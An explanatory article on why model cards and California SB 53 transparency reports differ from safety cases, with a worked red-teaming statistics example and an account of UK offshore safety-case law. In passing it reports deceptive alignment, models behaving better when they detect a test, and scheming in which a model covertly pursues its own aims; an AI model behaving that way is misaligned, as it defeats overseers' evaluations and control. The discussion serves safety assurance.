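# Why a model card or transparency report may not meet a legal requirement for a safety case

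## What are safety cases, model cards and transparency reports?

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write them, and in some of these industries work cannot start until a regulator has accepted the argument. A model card describes what a machine-learning model was built for, how it performed on tests, and where it performs badly. A transparency report is a document that some recent artificial intelligence (AI) laws, most notably California's, require a developer to publish when it releases a powerful new model.

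Safety cases, model cards and transparency reports can share much of their material, including test results. But they developed in different settings and for different readers, so a developer that has written one does not necessarily meet a legal requirement for another.

The problem mostly concerns frontier AI, the usual name for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Developers already publish long safety documents about these models, but safety cases for them are a newer idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the surge of interest in safety cases to 2024 and notes that the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both added them to their safety policies.

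### Safety cases

According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. British regulations required them for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies in industries like these had traditionally assured safety by following specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole, which a safety case requires them to do.

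Both papers take their definition of a safety case from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence standard. As Feakins and colleagues quote it, a safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and the evidence must provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment".

An AI *system* includes the trained *model* and whatever the developer has put around it, such as input and output filters, user monitoring and access limits. Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case for a frontier system might contain, and their specification of the system covers the model's architecture and training as well as its safeguards and access arrangements.

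*Application* and *operating environment* mean the use and the setting. Both may be narrow for industrial machinery. A general-purpose chatbot has millions of users with their own purposes, so its setting depends largely on who can access the model and how. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The imaginary developer also states when its argument expires. It allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding (software that people build around a model to get more out of it) and for a certain amount of further training. Beyond those limits, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

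Feakins and colleagues interpret "safe" as "acceptably safe", and Buhl and colleagues as "safe enough". The qualifiers are needed because nobody runs a reactor or an aircraft at zero risk. Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard, and they define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the others. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk. In Britain the usual test is whether the duty holder has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that it can stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

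A developer can also set a numerical limit on risk. In the sketch, a yearly probability of one in ten million or higher of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure such a probability for a present-day AI system. Still, a stated limit of some kind gives a reviewer something to compare the evidence with.

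Safety cases are meant to be reviewed. Typically the developer writes the case, somebody else examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator decides whether to approve it. Sometimes the regulator both examines the case and makes the decision. Everyone starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. In established practice, work on the case begins when the system is being designed and continues until it is retired. Feakins and colleagues criticize much of the writing on AI safety cases for instead treating the case as something a developer assembles at release.

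### Model cards and system cards

Model cards are much newer than safety cases and began with a different concern. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) was a response to systems, many of them for analysing faces, whose errors were discovered only after organisations had deployed them and the people affected had complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The documentation for trained models, if there was any, gave prospective users little chance of foreseeing such failures.

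"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that each released model come with a record of one or two pages. The record has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people and the conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The paper borrowed from the datasheets that electronics makers supply with components and, for the entry on unsuitable uses, from the warning labels on food and toys.

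"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card breaks down results by age and sex, and reports a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, meaning that when the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong unusually often. Someone picking out cheerful holiday pictures might not mind, but someone planning to use the program on a varied public might look for another one. Like a label, the card provides information and leaves readers to decide whether the program suits their purpose.

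Mitchell and colleagues meant a model card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks. The judgement that the model was fit for release was therefore made earlier, and none of the card's nine headings requires the developer to explain the reasoning behind it. Under ethical considerations, the group advised developers to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm was and how severe. Where this was impossible, developers were to note that they had considered the risks and that these remained unknown. A model card with that entry is still complete and honest, but a safety case with the same entry for a serious hazard would lack an essential part of its argument.

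"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. The paper says it is unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, so it recommends using them alongside other tools, such as outside audits.

Documentation then expanded from models to systems. In February 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published a prototype "system card" for the software that ranks posts in an Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives as the reason that one model may do different work in different products. An image classifier could help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend enjoyable ones in another, and a card about the classifier alone would not show which. The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine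 Learning* by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. It called the existing approaches to model documentation "necessarily descriptive in nature", and Meta's system cards were also descriptive, although they covered more.

OpenAI adopted the name "system card" for its safety documents. It attached one to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and that autumn a footnote in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) credited "the concepts of model cards and system cards" as inspiration. The DALL·E 3 card, which covers an image generator, shows that the form had grown well beyond a two-page label. It describes how OpenAI filtered the training data, the blocklists and classifiers around the model, and the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The testers used the image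 generator both through ChatGPT and through the programming interface that other companies use. OpenAI warned that the safeguards sometimes differed between the two and that this could change the results, a warning that a card about the model alone would not have included.

Developers use the terms "system card" and "model card" inconsistently. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) counts 22 system cards from Meta and lists OpenAI among the developers that publish them for frontier models, while Google has kept the term "model card" for its Gemini models. OpenAI issued a system card for GPT-5 and a model card for its gpt-oss models in the same year. Anyone comparing such a document with a legal requirement has to read its contents, because its title is a poor guide to them.

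### Transparency reports

Here, "transparency report" means the document defined by California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. Companies have long used the same phrase for other publications, such as counts of government requests for user data. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the transparency report among the law's four main duties, and the developer must complete it before making a new frontier model available to others.

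The law firm ZwillGen lists the basic contents of a transparency report as the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These assessments follow the developer's *frontier AI framework*, its written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk across all its models. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lets a developer publish all of this inside a system card or model card.

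A single document can be both what developers call a system card and what the law calls a transparency report. It is also a safety case only if it contains an argument that the system is safe.

### Disclosure and demonstration

Describing a system is different from arguing that it is safe, even when both use the same facts. Buhl and colleagues write that a safety case is "not just a collection of decision-relevant information". In its technical report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI wrote that its safety work had cut the model's tendency to answer requests for disallowed content by 82% compared with GPT-3.5. A reader cannot tell from this figure how often the model still answered, how often would be too often, or whether the test requests resembled those that determined users would send. OpenAI also acknowledged that people could still get bad behaviour out of the model with jailbreaks, which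 are prompts that defeat its safeguards. A safety case would have to explain why, given the 82% reduction and the jailbreaks, the remaining risk was tolerable for this product and these users.

The distinction is not always clear in practice. Feakins and colleagues observe that developers already implicitly accept residual risks when they publish system cards. A developer could also put a full safety argument into a document it calls a system card, and that document would be a safety case.

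Whether a document is published or submitted to a regulator is separate from what it contains. Anyone can read a published document, including researchers and journalists who may find mistakes, but no reader has a duty to respond. A regulator that receives a document may have the power to ask for more information. California uses both methods. According to Mayer Brown's summary, developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Submission does not imply approval, because an agency can receive a document without having a duty to judge it. A company can also publish a safety case that no agency has seen.

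The most important legal distinction is between a duty to disclose and a duty to demonstrate. A developer with a duty to disclose must release certain information, and it breaches that duty if it leaves something out or gets it wrong. If it accurately reports alarming results, it has met the duty, though it may have breached another. A developer with a duty to demonstrate must show that a condition holds, for instance that risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It must report fully and truthfully, but it still fails if its evidence is thin. After a disclosure, the public bears any remaining uncertainty about safety, whereas a company that must demonstrate safety has to reduce that uncertainty or go without permission.

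California's transparency report is a form of disclosure. It must include the *results* of risk assessments, but those results don't have to stay below any set level of risk. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". In the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that safety would also depend in part on developers taking due care.

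The table compares the documents. System cards share a row with model cards because both have the same kind of author and the same legal standing.

| Document | Author | Main reader | Question it answers | Must anyone approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The developer or operator of the system | A reviewer and a decision-maker, often a regulator | Why is this system safe enough for this use in this setting? | Yes, where the law makes a regulator's acceptance a condition; otherwise the company decides for itself |
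| Model card or system card | The developer | Users, other developers, researchers, the public | What is this model or system for, how did it perform, and what are its known limits? | No |
| Transparency report (California) | The developer of a frontier model | The public | What must the developer disclose about this release? | No |

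## What does a safety case argue that a model card leaves open?

A safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe, and it must include whatever a doubtful reader would need to accept that conclusion. Much of this material does not belong on a model card.

### From the top claim to the evidence

The parts of a safety case are easier to see with an ordinary machine than with a chatbot. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), a manual for drawing safety arguments as diagrams, uses a fictional factory press as its running example. The example's conclusion, usually called the top claim, is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a named plant.

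People who write safety cases often get the first line wrong. They write that the machine has interlocks, when the reader wants to know whether the risk has gone down. An AI developer makes the same mistake by opening with "the model underwent extensive red teaming". That describes a process, and a developer can red-team a model extensively and find that it is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes.

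A claim of safety holds only under certain conditions, so the author next states the scope. For an AI system, this covers who can access it and how much it can change before the argument no longer applies. Buhl and colleagues say the author may also exclude uses, such as medical diagnosis, but may then have to explain what will stop people from using the system that way. A model card also lists unsuitable uses, but its author need not show that anyone will heed the list. The scope can also be too narrow to be useful. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a system that is "safe on Tuesdays", which would be little help to somebody deciding whether to approve it for the whole week.

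An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and everything below it in the argument depends on it. For instance, an author who plans to show that the engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list is assuming that the list contains all the credible ones. Writing this assumption down lets a reviewer challenge it.

That assumption is a weak point for frontier AI. Engineers have long known how presses injure people, but Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, though AI researchers tend to speak of threat models. Their illustrative safety case deals with two. The first is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's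 aims while pursuing different ones. But the top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, so a reviewer could fairly ask about all the other routes to a catastrophe. Similarly, if a system card doesn't mention a risk, a reader can't tell whether the developer ruled it out or never thought of it.

The author then divides the top claim into sub-claims, and keeps dividing those until each is specific enough to settle with evidence. In the press example, one sub-claim is that the danger of operators trapping their hands in the drive machinery is sufficiently mitigated. Below it is a more specific claim, that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also shows a version without the middle step, in which the claim that the whole press is safe rests directly on the cage. The cage may be good, but a reader can't see why it makes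 the press safe. The manual calls this gap a "leap of faith". Many test results in a system card have the same gap, because the card doesn't include the intermediate claim that would connect them to the system's safety.

Each division needs a reason why the smaller claims, taken together, are enough. Buhl and colleagues describe several arguments that a frontier AI developer might use. One is that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. If it could, the developer might argue that control measures would prevent the harm, that the system can be trusted not to cause it, or that other AI systems have verified that it won't. They consider the argument from inability the best established and say that system cards "arguably already make" it.

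In practice, an inability argument is often that a model stayed below some threshold of dangerous capability. The threshold usually comes from the developer's own frontier AI framework, and Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case has to justify the threshold too. Its author must explain why a model just below the threshold is safe enough to release in the way the developer intends, which is a larger task than showing that the developer followed its framework.

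Evidence can include test results, mathematical proofs, expert judgements and records of procedures. A reviewer checks that the evidence exists, that competent people or reliable tools produced it, and that it bears on the claim. Test results from an earlier version of a program may be weak evidence about a later version, so a developer that tests one version of a model and releases another has to explain why the results apply to the released version. Two pieces of evidence can also provide little more support than one. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of two analyses that both start from the same flawed model of the system.

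The author also has to address contrary evidence. "A good assurance case cannot be selective", the manual says. "Assurance case" is the general term for arguments of this kind about safety, security or other properties. Contrary evidence can *rebut* a claim by contradicting it, as an old incident report would if it described a failure that supposedly never happened. It can also *undercut* a claim by breaking the inference behind it while leaving the facts intact. For example, learning that a road is private undercuts the inference that a driver travelling at 80 miles an hour on it is breaking the speed limit. A working jailbreak would rebut the claim that a model always refuses dangerous requests. Evidence that a model behaves better when it detects a test would undercut the inference from its test scores to its ordinary behaviour, even if every score was accurate. Buhl and colleagues regard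 this behaviour as a serious prospect for future systems.

A safety case cannot prove its top claim with certainty, because a fact that undercuts it could always turn up. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) say the purpose of a safety case is to provide justifiable confidence that the claim is true, and then ask how much confidence that is. In a summary of Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that a claim may itself state a probability, for example that a system will fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is called on. Confidence in that claim is separate from the probability it states, and a decision-maker needs to know whether the developer has excellent grounds for the figure or hardly any.

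Some risk will remain after all this, and the author has to identify it and say who accepts it. Feakins and colleagues give an example of a developer doing part of this. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method could cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues call this an implicit argument for risk reduction, and the remaining scheming may be residual risk that the developer has accepted. A full safety case would state and justify that acceptance. It would also cover any new risk that a fix introduced. For instance, training on human feedback may reduce dangerous answers but make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

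Finally, the author says what would invalidate the argument, such as a new jailbreak. Buhl and colleagues also want developers to keep checking the numbers after release. If the case relies on a certain refusal rate, for example, the developer should measure that rate among real users. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that when a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier may update the model without notice. The company's safety case may then cover an older version than the one it is using.

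### Goal Structuring Notation and Claims, Arguments, Evidence

An author can write all of this in ordinary prose, but reviewers complain that they have to perform "industrial archaeology" on long documents to find the argument. Safety engineers have developed notations to make the argument easier to follow.

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. An author draws each claim as a box and connects it by arrows to the claims or evidence that support it. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case using GSN. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a simpler scheme from the British safety consultancy Adelard. The table matches the main elements of the two schemes, using the press as the example, with an invented inspection report added.

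| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant |
| Reasoning | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | Address every identified operating hazard |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Evidence | Inspection report on the safety cage |
| Scope | Context | Notes attached to the claim | This plant |
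| Assumption | Assumption (oval marked A) | A claim marked as an assumption, in Assurance 2.0 | The list contains every credible hazard |

GSN prevents circular arguments because it doesn't allow the arrows to form a loop. An author can't argue, for example, that a model is safe because it passed the tests and that the tests are adequate because the model is safe. A hollow diamond under a claim means the author has not yet supported it. The 2021 edition added a dashed arrow for a challenge to part of the argument, and a cross for a part that a challenge has defeated. An author can also attach a separate argument about confidence to any link, for instance to explain why a test is good enough evidence for the claim above it.

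GSN uses the word "argument" for the whole chain of claims, while CAE uses it for the reasoning that connects one claim to its support, which Lee and colleagues describe as a bridge. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives the example "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards". It lets authors omit this reasoning and connect a claim directly to its evidence when the audience will understand the link.

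Leaving out the reasoning is reasonable for wiring, since electrical engineers broadly agree on what conformity to a standard shows. It is riskier in AI because there is no comparable agreement about what a red-teaming score shows. Feakins and colleagues fault one published AI template for this omission.

A diagram in either notation helps a reader find a weak step in the argument more quickly, but it does not make the argument sound. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states that using GSN does not establish the truth of anything written in it.

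### An example: no successes in 1,000 attacks

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot to the public. Its system card reports that testers tried 1,000 times to get instructions for a chemical weapon out of the model and obtained no harmful completions, meaning answers that would help someone build one. Such attacks could still succeed at a rate too low for 1,000 attempts to reliably detect.

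Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and assume for now that every attempt has the same chance and that they are independent of one another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that remains plausible after a clean run, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, or

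p ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 attempts this comes to 0.3%, which statisticians call the 95% upper confidence bound. If the true success rate were 0.3%, 1,000 attempts would still produce no successes about one time in twenty, and less often at higher rates.

If users make 10,000 such attempts a month, a success rate of 0.3% would mean about 30 successes. The true number could be zero, but the test cannot distinguish between zero and 30, so a developer who claims that the chatbot is safe enough has to be comfortable with either. A single success during testing would have raised the bound only to about 0.47%, or 47 successes a month.

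Even the figure of 30 is optimistic unless the developer can establish several more things, the first being that the attacks were representative. If the testers typed only single questions in English, the result is weak evidence about long conversations, other languages or uploaded files. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without covering those cases.

Real attackers also adapt, trying something else when the model refuses. Even without adapting, a user who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of success, would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. A user who learned from each refusal could do better, and could then post the working prompt for others to copy. A developer therefore needs results from testers who had the time, skill and permission to keep changing their approach.

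The upper bound also depends on the trials being independent. The testers may have written 50 attack prompts and tried each with 20 slightly different requests. If the variants of a prompt nearly always succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 50 trials than to 1,000, and the upper bound is nearly 6%. With 10,000 attempts a month, that would allow almost 600 successes.

A person or an automatic grader also had to decide which answers were harmful. If an automatic grader misses one harmful answer in five, the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%. That change is small, but the developer would have to test the grader to know it was small.

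*Severity* affects how much these numbers matter. Thirty rude jokes a month would be embarrassing, but thirty sets of usable instructions for a chemical weapon would be alarming, even though most recipients would presumably lack the materials, skill or intention to use them. The developer needs to explain what happens between a harmful answer and actual harm, and give evidence for that explanation.

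The developer may have safeguards besides the model's refusals. Suppose one is a monitor that watches accounts and blocks nine out of ten harmful answers before the user sees them. It would cut thirty successful attacks to three, but only if it works as well against the attacks that get past the model as against the rest. It may work less well, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model might also get past the monitor.

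Finally, the model card lacks a *stated tolerance*. If the developer will accept an average of one usable answer a month, and can defend that figure, then an upper bound of three is too high to support the claim of safety, even with a perfect test result and a good monitor. The developer could run 10,000 test attempts instead of 1,000. If all of them failed, the bound would be 0.03%, which allows three successes a month before monitoring and 0.3 after it. Or it could restrict access until it expected no more than about 3,000 attempts a month. Without the monitor, and with the original traffic, it would need around 30,000 test attempts, all unsuccessful, to lower the bound to one success a month.

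The marks in this outline of the argument show what a typical system card would supply, judging by the kind of material in OpenAI's card for DALL·E 3. Individual cards vary.

- **Top claim:** the chatbot, as released, poses an acceptably low risk of giving users instructions for a chemical weapon. *Missing, or only implied.*
  - **Scope:** this version of the model, with these safeguards, through the public website. *Supplied.*
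  - **Assumption:** users make at most 10,000 attempts a month. *Missing.*
  - **Tolerance:** an average of one usable answer a month, with a reason for choosing that figure. *Missing.*
  - **Sub-claim:** the developer has identified the serious ways in which people could misuse the chatbot for this purpose. *Partly supplied, as a list of the risks tested.*
  - **Sub-claim:** at most 0.3% of attempts get past the model.
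    - **Evidence:** 0 harmful completions in 1,000 attempts. *Supplied.*
    - **Reasoning:** the attempts were independent, and resembled those of determined users who adapt. *Partly supplied, as a description of the testing.*
  - **Sub-claim:** the monitor blocks nine out of ten answers that get past the model.
    - **Evidence:** a description of the monitor. *Supplied.*
    - **Evidence:** its success rate against attacks that beat the model. *Missing.*
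  - **Counter-evidence:** known jailbreaks, and why they don't defeat the argument. *Partly supplied: the card reports jailbreaks but leaves them unanswered.*
  - **Residual risk:** up to three usable answers a month, which is above the tolerance. *Missing.*
  - **Expiry:** a new version of the model, a new jailbreak, or more than 10,000 attempts a month. *Missing.*

The system card supplies most of the facts in the outline. It mainly lacks the lines that would let a reader discover that the argument fails. For example, nobody can see that three answers a month is too many until someone has written down both that figure and the limit of one.

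### When the title misleads

This distinction is arguably too sharp. A system card that included every line of the outline above and spelled out the reasoning could reasonably be called a safety case, even if it had a different title and no diagram.

The objection is correct, since neither the definition of a safety case nor the GSN manual requires boxes and arrows. The manual even has an annex on converting a written argument into a diagram, which implies that the argument can exist in prose first. A developer could also spread the argument over several documents, with the thresholds in its frontier AI framework, the results in its system card and the reasons for the thresholds in a research paper. If these documents fit together and refer to one another, a reviewer could treat them as one safety case.

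Buhl and colleagues and Feakins and colleagues both see implicit arguments in existing system cards. A sympathetic reader can often reconstruct such an argument, but has to supply the missing steps. Given the result of 0 in 1,000, one reader might assume that the tests resembled real attacks, and another that they were preliminary to harder ones. The developer has committed itself to neither reading. If the chatbot later causes harm, the developer can say with some justification that it never claimed the tests were representative. A safety case would commit the developer to explicit claims that other people can check and hold against it.

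A document called a safety case may also contain hardly any argument, even if it has a diagram on every page. The first step in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's procedure for reviewers is partly meant to weed out structures that follow the notation but contain no valid claims. An author can also choose claims that are true but useless. The manual's example is "some hazards have been identified", which would be easy to support for almost any system. The author may also have collected only the evidence that favoured release. Feakins and colleagues use the established term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what a company has already decided.

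Even a safety case with a bad argument gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge. If the developer in the example claimed that its 1,000 attempts were representative, a reviewer who showed that they were all in English could point to that claim and ask for better evidence. If the developer had reported only the score, the reviewer would first have to ask what the developer meant it to prove.

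So a lawyer comparing a document with a legal duty should look for the top claim, the tolerance, the reasoning and the treatment of contrary evidence. If all four are present, the developer has made a safety case. The duty may also include other requirements, such as submission to a regulator before work begins, and publishing a complete argument on the company's website would not satisfy that one.

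## Where does the law already require a safety case, and how does a regulator judge one?

An oil company may not run a production platform in British waters until a regulator has accepted its safety case. The regulator has published its timetable, its instructions to inspectors and the principles it uses to assess cases. These documents show in some detail what happens when the law requires a company to demonstrate safety.

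### From Piper Alpha to the 2015 Regulations

In July 1988, hydrocarbons leaked and ignited on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, killing 165 workers and two rescuers. In *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*, Pape (1992) called the disaster the world's worst offshore accident.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations. The first would require every operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later called this the report's central recommendation. Cullen also proposed that a specialist division of HSE become the single regulator of offshore safety. According to Barrell (1992), the government immediately accepted the whole report.

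The first regulations followed in 1992, and operators had until the end of November 1995 to get their safety cases approved. Hudson explained in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* that operating an installation after that date without a safety case approved by HSE would be an offence.

Ministers issued new versions in 2005 and 2015. The current version, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (the 2015 Regulations), implemented a European Union (EU) directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. It stayed in force after Britain left the EU, and amendments have since extended it to carbon storage and offshore hydrogen production.

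The Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator, now assesses the safety cases. It still uses HSE's assessment principles, according to HSE's *Safety Cases* web page.

### What the document must contain

The 2015 Regulations define a safety case as a document containing the particulars they list. A document without those particulars is not a safety case in law, even if the operator calls it one.

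Some of the particulars are plain facts about the installation, its equipment, its location and the work people will do there. A model card has much the same kind of content. But the operator must also include "sufficient particulars to demonstrate" that:

- its management system is adequate to ensure that it complies with safety law and manages its contractors properly;
- it has adequate arrangements for audits, by people independent enough of the management system to be objective;
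- it has identified all the hazards that could cause a major accident;
- it has evaluated the risks, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control them.

A regulator can assess the third demonstration only if it knows what counts as a major accident. The law defines this for offshore operators, but frontier AI developers have no settled list of such events. The offshore definition includes a fire, explosion or loss of well control that causes death or serious injury, or has a significant potential to do so; major structural damage with the same potential; and any other work accident that kills or seriously injures five or more people.

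Mobile drilling rigs are the closest comparison to general-purpose AI models, because they do different jobs in different places. A rig's owner must identify the major hazards of every operation the rig is *capable* of performing, including operations nobody has planned. This is manageable because a rig has a limited number of functions. A chatbot developer with the same duty would find it hard to tell when the list of hazards was complete.

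The Regulations require other documents besides the safety case, including a corporate major accident prevention policy. This policy sets out a company's aims and arrangements for controlling major risks across all its installations, and the responsibilities of its directors. A frontier AI framework has a similar role. An operator with a good policy must still show that a particular platform is safe enough, and a developer's framework likewise doesn't establish whether a particular model is safe enough.

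Offshore law requires only notification for some steps, not the regulator's acceptance. The operator of a planned production platform sends the regulator a design notification, and the regulator replies with comments. A company that wants to drill a well normally gives 21 days' notice and may start unless the regulator objects. A company therefore has to check whether an activity requires notification or demonstration.

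### From submission to decision

The operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before operations begin. The owner of a mobile rig must submit one at least three months before moving the rig into British waters to work there. The regulator can agree to a shorter period in either case.

Under the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021), a case manager does an initial review in the first 15 days and returns the case if it has little prospect of acceptance. If it passes, specialists examine the parts in their own fields. A specialist who finds a problem records it as an "assessment issue". The operator must formally respond, and the specialist can send back an inadequate response.

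An assessment manager then collects the specialists' conclusions and makes a recommendation. A separate decision-maker decides by day 90 for a mobile rig and by day 180 for a production platform, unless the parties agree to an extension. The regulator has written procedures for disagreements between professionals and for decisions it considers finely balanced.

This process gives the regulator two powers that a reader of a published system card lacks. The regulator can demand more information, and the 2015 Regulations require the operator to provide it and make any necessary changes to the case. It can also withhold acceptance while it waits, and the operator cannot legally use the platform until the case is accepted.

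According to *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guide for its inspectors, it is an offence to operate without an accepted safety case, but not to submit one late or incomplete. HSE wrote the guide for the 2005 regulations, but the four demonstrations are largely the same in the current version.

### What acceptance means

Acceptance is the regulator's formal decision that the safety case meets the legal requirements. By accepting it, the regulator has decided that the document makes a reasoned case for health and safety. HSE tells its inspectors that this decision is a matter of professional judgement and that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". The company that runs the platform remains responsible for it.

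HSE's legal adviser considered three criteria a reasonable basis for that decision. First, there should be no apparent breach of safety law on major hazards, unless the breach is trivial or the case includes a plan to correct it. Second, the case must contain all the required facts. Third, none of the required demonstrations may be deficient.

HSE also specifies what makes a demonstration deficient, and an accurate description could fail on any of these grounds. The management system may look unlikely to keep the company within the law, or the audit arrangements unlikely to achieve their purpose. The operator may have identified hazards or assessed risks so poorly that decisions based on the results would be invalid. Or the operator could reasonably take further measures to reduce risk.

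The standard of proof is lower than this might suggest, because HSE takes "demonstrate" to mean "show", not "prove". Inspectors should usually accept information that is convincing on its face, and should use their judgement rather than extensive scrutiny. They do not verify the facts in the case as part of the assessment, so HSE regards an intentionally misleading case as a serious contravention.

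Some checking happens outside the paperwork review. The 2015 Regulations require each operator to have an independent verifier examine the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent one. The operator must consider the verifier's reports and reservations before it states in its submission that its list of this equipment and its maintenance arrangements are suitable. Inspectors also visit installations. An AI law that copied only the paperwork review would omit much of what makes the paperwork believable.

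Even a full safety case system can fail to prevent an accident. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod fleet when one of the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006.

### What assessors look for

The March 2006 edition of HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* lists 36 principles. The first is that the facts in a safety case should be detailed enough to support its arguments. Facts belong in the case because its conclusions depend on them, and an operator could fill several volumes with accurate descriptions and still leave those conclusions unsupported.

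Suppose a safety case describes two fire pumps, with their capacity and maintenance schedule. An assessor would want to know whether the pumps would work in the emergency they are meant for. HSE expects the operator to consider whether its emergency systems would work during a fire, after the shock of an explosion, or under water. It also expects the operator to allow for partial or complete failure of those systems, and to make sure that staff would still be available to carry out emergency procedures. The same doubt applied to the chatbot's monitor in the earlier example.

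HSE expects the operator to show how it looked for hazards as well as what it found. It names several acceptable methods, from checklists to formal studies of how equipment might fail, and expects the operator to explain why the chosen method suited the installation. The operator should also consider combinations of events, such as a gas leak followed by a failure to isolate the leaking equipment. For AI, the equivalent would be explaining how the developer arrived at its list of dangerous capabilities.

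Several of the principles concern how an accurate figure can mislead. For example, an operator can divide a substantial risk into parts that each look trivial, then dismiss them one at a time. HSE therefore asks what criteria the operator used to set smaller risks aside, and warns against dividing risks too finely.

Averages can also understate risk. If a platform has people on board for one month in twelve, their average risk over the calendar year is only about a twelfth of the risk for a full year of occupation. The average is low because of the empty months, and is a poor measure of how dangerous the platform is when people are there. HSE prefers the figure for an occupied year in such cases. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by averaging a failure rate over all conversations when the dangerous failures were concentrated in a few.

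The operator must also account for uncertainty. Quantified risk assessment (QRA) estimates the likelihood and consequences of accidents in numbers, which depend on assumptions and data that may be poor. HSE is especially wary of QRA when an operator uses it to justify *not* taking a precaution. If a precaution is unnecessary according to the QRA but engineering judgement or good practice supports taking it, the operator must explain the conflict in detail. HSE accepts qualitative methods instead of numbers where the operator can explain why they are appropriate.

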